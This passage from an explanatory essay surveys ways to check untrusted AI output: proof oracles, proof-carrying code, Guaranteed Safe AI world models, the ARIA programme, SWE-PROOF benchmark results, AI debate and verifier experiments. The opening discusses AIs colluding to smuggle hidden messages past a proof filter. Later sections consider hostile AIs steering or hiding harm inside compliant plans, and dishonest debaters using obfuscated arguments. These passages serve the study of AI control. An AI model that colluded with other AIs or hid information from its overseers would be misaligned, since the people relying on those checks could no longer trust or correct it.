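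Commenters objected that AIs in the same position might predict one another's choices and cooperate without communicating. Some AIs would then accept being destroyed so that a later one could get a proof containing a hidden message past the filter. Christiano at first replied that an AI that cared only about its own reward would have no reason to do this, but he later added a note to the post saying "This scheme doesn't work at all."

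*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* deals with a false "no" differently, by using interactive proofs to make the AI prove its negative answers too. To steer the owner to 97, the AI would have to prove that 8051 has no factor from 65 to 96, and it can't, because 83 is one. It can still refuse to answer, but then the owner gets no proof of either a yes or a no, and stops. The AI can therefore block the search but can't choose its result. In principle this works for every problem in PSPACE. The post leaves open how much extra work the AI would have to do. The amount could be prohibitive, as it was for the red and blue colouring of the numbers up to 7,825.

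The method needs a question whose answer a program can check. In *The NP genie*, Aaronson imagines a genie that answers any question, such as where the wreck of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 lies, if it can point to evidence that convinces competent people. In the comments, Noah Stephens-Davidowitz objected that people are poor checkers. If someone asked for a plan to stop climate change, the genie would only have to find one that people expect to work.

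### The Riemann hypothesis as a single bit

Alice's example, the Riemann hypothesis, would have suited the oracle well because its formal statement was fixed in Mathlib long before anyone had a proof. A 1 from a sound checker would have shown that the hypothesis is true, and number theorists could have used it immediately in all the results that depend on it.

They would have had nothing to study, though. Rubinstein's guide lists the published results that the Lean proof uses, and he could not have compiled that list from a single bit. Nobody could have shortened the proof to 76,000 lines or checked it again. If somebody finds another kernel bug next year, anyone can run the published proof through a corrected kernel, whereas the oracle's owner would have only a 1 from a checker with a known fault.

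Publication opened the channel that Alice had closed. The Lean and Mathlib communities checked an inert export, so any malicious code in the source files could not affect their checks. This protects the checkers' computers, but not people who read the 17 million lines, written with an AI, in search of new ideas.

Bob was right that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not show anyone how to build a safe AI. His view that people rarely know what they want proved is less true outside his own field. Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures has 3,604 statements ready to submit, and an oracle's answers to all of them would fit in 451 bytes. For alignment, *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* names 20 problems, beginning with encryption that quantum computers can't break. But it assumes that the oracle writes the formal specification itself and summarises its proofs for human readers,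 and both the specification and the summaries can carry a lot of information out of the oracle.

Some software projects already use little more than the checker's verdict on a proof. Philipp's project, for example, does this with the proofs its AI agents write. But the agents also write the programs, and a program thousands of lines long can also convey a lot of information.

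## Proofs about programs, physical systems and informal claims

People who run a stranger's program usually either trust the stranger or shut the program off from the rest of the computer. In the 1990s the computer scientist George Necula proposed *proof-carrying code*, in which the program arrives with a proof that it is safe to run. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, trace the idea to Necula's 1998 thesis. The exchange goes as follows:

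1. The host, which will run the program, publishes a safety policy. For example, it might allow a program to read only the 64 bytes of one network packet.
2. The supplier sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The host goes through the program's instructions and works out a formula which, if true, guarantees that the program obeys the policy.
4. The host checks that the supplier has proved this formula. If so, it runs the program without monitoring what the program reads.

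Suppose the program reads byte 2k + 1 of the packet for any whole number k with 0 ≤ k < 32. The bytes are numbered from 0 to 63, so the formula is "if k < 32, then 2k + 1 < 64". The proof is short, because k is at most 31, so 2k + 1 is at most 63. If somebody changes the 32 to 33 before the program reaches the host, the host computes a different formula, which the old proof doesn't prove because it is false for k = 32. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the program or who has handled it since.

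A program can obey this policy and still do its job badly. Proving that it does its job requires a specification of the job and usually a much longer proof. In *We have proof automation now*, Langley (2026) recalls that the team that verified seL4, the core of an operating system, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming, and wrote over 20 lines of proof for every line of C. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan of a British research programme, Ammann reports that seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people aboard.

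Langley expects language models to remove much of this effort. To test this, Langley built a decompressor for the Zstandard file format in Lean. Zstandard's decoder moves between numbered states, each standing for a symbol. In Langley's 16-state example, five states stand for the letter B, and they lead to states 4–7, 8–11, 12–15, 0–1 and 2–3. Together these ranges cover all 16 states without overlapping. In Lean, a rule like this can be a theorem that the kernel checks, whereas in most programming languages it ends up as a comment that later programmers may overlook.

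### Five hundred bug reports

Most programming work starts from existing code and a vague request. In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) tested whether formal proof helps with such work. They started with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports, each with a known correct patch (a change to the code) and hidden tests. For each report, AI agents wrote a formal specification, a version of the fix that a verifier can check, and a proof.

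One bug report describes the plotting library matplotlib cutting off part of a histogram. The specification for the fix requires a box that contains every point of the plot and has a point on each of its four sides. Without the second condition, a box much larger than the plot would also satisfy the specification.

The proofs leave two gaps. A fix usually calls other functions in the same library, and proving them all correct would take too long, so the agents wrote axioms describing what the functions do. The verifiers also work on their own languages, so they check a translation of the Python patch. The agents tested the axioms on random inputs and compared each translation with the real code on at least 100,000 inputs. They also made sure that the original, faulty code failed the specification. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the step from a verified fix to a working patch "is not a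 proof".

They then gave the reports to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model than the one that wrote most of Philipp's verified checkers. The ranges in the table cover three verifiers.

| What Claude received | Reports resolved, according to the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| The report alone | 85.0% |
| The report and a verifier, with instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The report and the location of the fix | 88.2% |
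| The report, a verifier and a correct formal specification | 94.0–96.2% |
| The report and a correct specification in structured English | 97.8% |

Passing the tests was weak evidence that a patch was correct. When Claude had only the report, 425 of its patches passed. AI auditors found inputs on which 134 of these (32 percent) behaved differently from the known correct patch. Ma and colleagues count all 134 as failures, although some may differ only in behaviour that the report did not specify.

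Specifications in English produced the most patches that passed the tests, but their success rate fell from 97.8 to 80.0 percent after the same audit. With formal specifications, requiring a verified fix lowered the rate by only 0.9 percentage points on average. Ma and colleagues conclude that only formal specifications close the gap between passing the tests and being correct. The comparison is uneven because patches written from formal specifications had to satisfy a verifier and judges of the translation, but were not checked by the auditors who searched for differences from the correct patch.

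Claude gained nothing by writing its own specifications. In a separate test of specification writing, only 56 percent of Claude's specifications passed an audit by other AI systems. The faulty ones usually described some functions correctly but left out others that the fix needed, so a wrong patch could satisfy them. A theorem statement that is too weak has the same problem. Among the specifications Claude wrote while fixing bugs, 92 percent failed the audit when the patch failed the hidden tests, compared with 51 percent when it passed. A poor specification is therefore a warning sign, but it does not show that the patch is wrong.

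Some changes have no useful specification of this kind. When Ma and colleagues applied the method to a harder set of 266 tasks, it worked with all three verifiers on 242. In 22 of the others, the patch made a change such as renaming or moving code, which no condition on a function's inputs and results can express.

### Machines that demand a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend proof-carrying code to anything an AI system might do in the world. They argue that people could demand a proof of safety for every action, even from an AI that nobody understands or trusts, because even a very intelligent system cannot prove a false statement.

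Tegmark and Omohundro would build this demand for proofs into hardware. Without a proof, graphics processors would not run a program, DNA synthesisers would not make a sequence, and drones would not fly. A terrorist group with an AI-designed virus would then have to get past a check at each stage. They expect that the programs with proofs will generally not be neural networks, which seem too messy to verify. Instead, an AI would discover a method and then write it as ordinary code with a proof.

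They call this the only path to AI that is guaranteed to stay under control. However, the guarantee covers only the statement that was proved. They recount that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000. A proof that the missiles would launch only after somebody entered the correct code would have been valid the whole time, even though the code was easy to guess.

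*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a proof of an AI system's safety needs. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate may prove that harm never happens, or only that its probability stays below some limit.

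They argue that testing cannot give this much assurance. OpenAI spent months evaluating the model behind ChatGPT, and users got around its precautions within a day of release. They also report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4 percent per decade. Bridge engineers did this without formal proofs, so the example supports the case for good models more than the case for proofs.

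A heated tank illustrates all three parts. A controller reads the temperature once a minute and switches the heater off for the next minute if the reading is 46 degrees or more. The specification is that the temperature stays below 50 degrees. In the world model, the temperature rises by at most 3 degrees a minute with the heater on and never rises with it off.

The certificate is the condition "the temperature is below 49". If the tank starts below 49, it stays below 49 under the model, because in each minute either the reading is below 46 and the temperature ends the minute below 49, or the heater is off and the temperature doesn't rise. For a power grid run by a neural network, people may be unable to write such a condition by hand. Ammann suggests training AI to find one.

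### A proof about the model and a machine in the world

If a fault makes the heater warm the tank by 5 degrees a minute, the proof about the tank stays valid, but the temperature can rise from 45.9 to 50.9. Andrew Dickson makes this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, which *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes and answers. Dickson's example is the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers had a guarantee that its software would run as designed, but no guarantee that the lander would reach the ground intact or that a transistor wouldn't fail.

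The proponents reply that a model can be safe to rely on without being exact. It has to allow everything that can really happen, but it may allow much more. The proof about the tank, for example, holds whether the temperature rises by 1 degree a minute or by 2.9. They would also add a monitor that compares events with the model and hands control to a simple backup when the two disagree. If the tank warmed by 4 degrees in a minute, the monitor would detect the mismatch at 49.9 degrees or below and could shut the heater off. At 5 degrees a minute, it might detect the mismatch too late.

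A safety guarantee depends on a model, and monitoring tests that model, so monitoring is useful even when there is a guarantee. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* disagrees, supporting monitoring but calling it "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". The same commenter also rejects the idea that anyone can build a model that is both safe to rely on and useful, and this objection is harder to answer. A model that allows every conceivable fault may allow a disaster whatever the AI does, in which case no proof of safety exists, but a narrower model may leave out the fault that occurs.

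The argument over viruses shows the difficulty. Dickson thinks that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating the whole body, molecule by molecule. The proponents would instead test every protein of the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it into a cell. They admit that this rule would also forbid some useful gene therapies. The test would need a reliable model of how proteins bind, and it wouldn't cover toxins, which can kill without infecting anyone.

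Dalrymple and colleagues concede that neither "harm" nor "cause" is easy to formalise in general. The reply to critics narrows the goal to avoiding specific states, such as an overloaded power line, which people would list for each application. It recommends the approach for electrical grids and supply chains but abandons it for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. Tegmark and Omohundro had hoped for proofs that an AI never lies.

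A hostile AI might also hide something harmful in a plan that meets the specification. The proponents suggest also requiring the AI to prove that no other plan meets the specification. The AI could then choose only whether to send that plan. Most practical problems have many acceptable plans, so people would usually have to settle for narrowing the AI's choice among them.

### Research moves back towards software

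The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, has run a programme on these ideas since 2024. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work on systems like power grids under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper.

ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains why the programme dropped its plan to develop specialised AI. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, had found that each new general-purpose model was better than expected and thought such models would gain most of the necessary skills anyway. In May 2026 Ammann, the new director, wrote that £18 million had moved from that plan to software tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also wrote that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time.

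The programme now starts with applications in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. Some work on physical systems continues, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes a project on pharmaceutical supply chains. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

World models are still the main obstacle. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes them in its research agenda and says that sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an AI agent learn its model from experience while building a symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. The paper cites work on several parts of this approach, but nobody has yet combined them for a system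 as complicated as a national grid.

### Two debaters and a judge

For many questions, nobody can write a specification. Suppose a language model drafts a contract with 10,000 clauses, and only a lawyer can say whether a clause is sound. No theory can express "this clause is sound" as a formula, so a person has to replace the checker, and the aim is to ask that person as few questions as possible.

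In a debate, one AI model claims that every clause is sound, and a second model tries to win by naming one that isn't. The lawyer reads only the named clause. The second model wins if it can find and name a bad clause among the 10,000, but it has nothing to name if all of them are sound.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018. They proved that a debate between ideal debaters lets a polynomial-time judge settle any problem in PSPACE, the same class that interactive proofs with a single prover reach. Debate keeps this power when the question depends on human judgement. The single-prover theorem does not carry over to such questions, because its protocol needs a formula that can be evaluated at extra points. In the sum-check example, the checker evaluated a polynomial at 5 and 7 although the original sum involved only 0 and 1, and a lawyer's opinions about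 clauses come with no such formula.

The 2018 result assumes the honest debater has unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) removed this requirement in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. If answering a question takes T steps, their honest debater needs roughly T · log T steps, and the number of human judgements does not depend on T. The honest debater wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. They also proved a version for human judgements that vary at random, and formalised that theorem in Lean.

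The theorem assumes that both debaters can predict human judgements accurately, and that the honest one can set out its reasoning in steps that people could check if they had enough time. The right answer is, by definition, the one that this long human review would reach, so debate does not correct mistakes that the reviewers would make.

Debate can also fail if the honest debater cannot find its opponent's mistake. In what researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest debater gives a long argument containing a flaw that neither side can locate. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the honest debater can carry out the whole computation.

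### Managing with one prover

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally able models, one of them truthful. They return to a single prover, although this cannot work for every question. For example, if the question is whether the number of bad clauses is odd, changing the judgement of any one clause changes the answer, so the observer would have to check every judgement.

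Their main protocols are for *robust* questions, whose answer stays the same if up to some fraction of the judgements change. An example is whether a company handled most of 10,000 complaints well, if the true figure is about 70 percent. With a fraction of 1 percent, the cryptographic version goes as follows:

1. The prover predicts the human judgement on every complaint and commits to the whole list with a hash.
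2. It gives a succinct argument that its answer follows from the list.
3. The observer picks 200 complaints at random, has the prover reveal its predictions for them, and asks a person to judge the same complaints.

To support a false answer, the prover needs wrong predictions for more than 1 percent of the complaints. The probability that all 200 checks miss these errors is at most about 13 percent, and further checks lower it quickly. The number of checks needed does not depend on the number of complaints.

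Chen and colleagues also use a contract as an example, but "every clause is sound" is not robust, because one bad clause out of 10,000 changes the answer. They suggest making questions robust by asking several people and taking the majority view, but with three people per clause, changing two of the 30,000 judgements can still reverse the verdict. They leave open how far redundancy can help in general. For a contract, a debater that searches for the one bad clause is more useful than random checks.

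Another of their protocols needs only one question, but the source of information must behave like a polynomial of low degree. They suggest turning a database, such as a copy of the web, into such a polynomial. The observer then has to know the polynomial's value at a random point. Calculating it generally means going through the whole database, so someone the observer trusts has to do it. A human judge could not supply the value.

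Chen and colleagues have not yet tested their protocols in practice. All the protocols require the observer to know which computation the prover should carry out, and they do not address what to do when nobody can describe that computation.

### When the judge does not know the subject

In an early experiment in 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to make its solutions to school mathematics problems easy to check, by writing them in a way that a smaller model could follow. They also trained it to write convincing wrong solutions. People with little time then became better at judging the honest solutions. The training used the problems' known answers.

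In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) gave much harder questions to newer models, without training them. The prover chooses an answer and supports it with three to five short claims. In each of up to 12 rounds, the verifier, another language model, accepts the argument, rejects it, or challenges its weakest claim. An answer counts as accepted only if the prover never changes it.

They used two sets of questions, GPQA Diamond, which covers graduate-level science, and Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder and broader.

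| Questions | Prover and verifier | Accepted answers that were right | Other answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.4% | 37.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 31.0% |

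On the science questions, Haiku's acceptance was useful evidence that an answer was right. On the harder set, the answers it accepted were right less often than those it did not accept. Sedoc and colleagues think that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted claims it could not judge at all. The strongest pair kept a wide gap in accuracy between the answers it accepted and the rest, though 41 percent of the accepted answers were wrong.

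The gap is a difference in accuracy, so nobody can calculate it without knowing the right answers. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that users can take a collapsed gap as a warning even without an answer key, but a user with a new question sees only that the verifier has accepted, whether or not it understood the argument.

Asking Sonnet the same science question eight times, and trusting the answer only when all eight agreed, worked better than questioning by Haiku. The unanimous answers, which covered 72 percent of the questions, were right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the answers that Haiku accepted. Haiku's questioning took fewer model calls, about three per question instead of eight. These figures apply only to a prover that defends what it considers the best answer, not to one that is trying to deceive.

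### What the observer takes on trust

| Subject | What a successful check confirms | What the observer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A program | The code meets its specification on every input it covers | The specification, the axioms about other code, any translation between languages, and the computer |
| A physical system | Nothing that the world model allows breaks the safety specification | All of these where they apply, and that the model allows everything that can really happen |
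| An informal claim | A few of the judge's answers fit the conclusion | The judge, and either an able and honest opponent or a conclusion that a few wrong answers cannot change |

The assumptions also become harder to test as proofs move from programs to physical systems to informal claims. Anyone with a copy of a library function can run it a million times and check whether it violates the axiom assumed about it. Engineers can heat a tank in a laboratory, but they can't test a power grid against every storm and equipment failure it might face. If a lawyer calls a clause sound, the only test may be to ask another lawyer or wait for a dispute.
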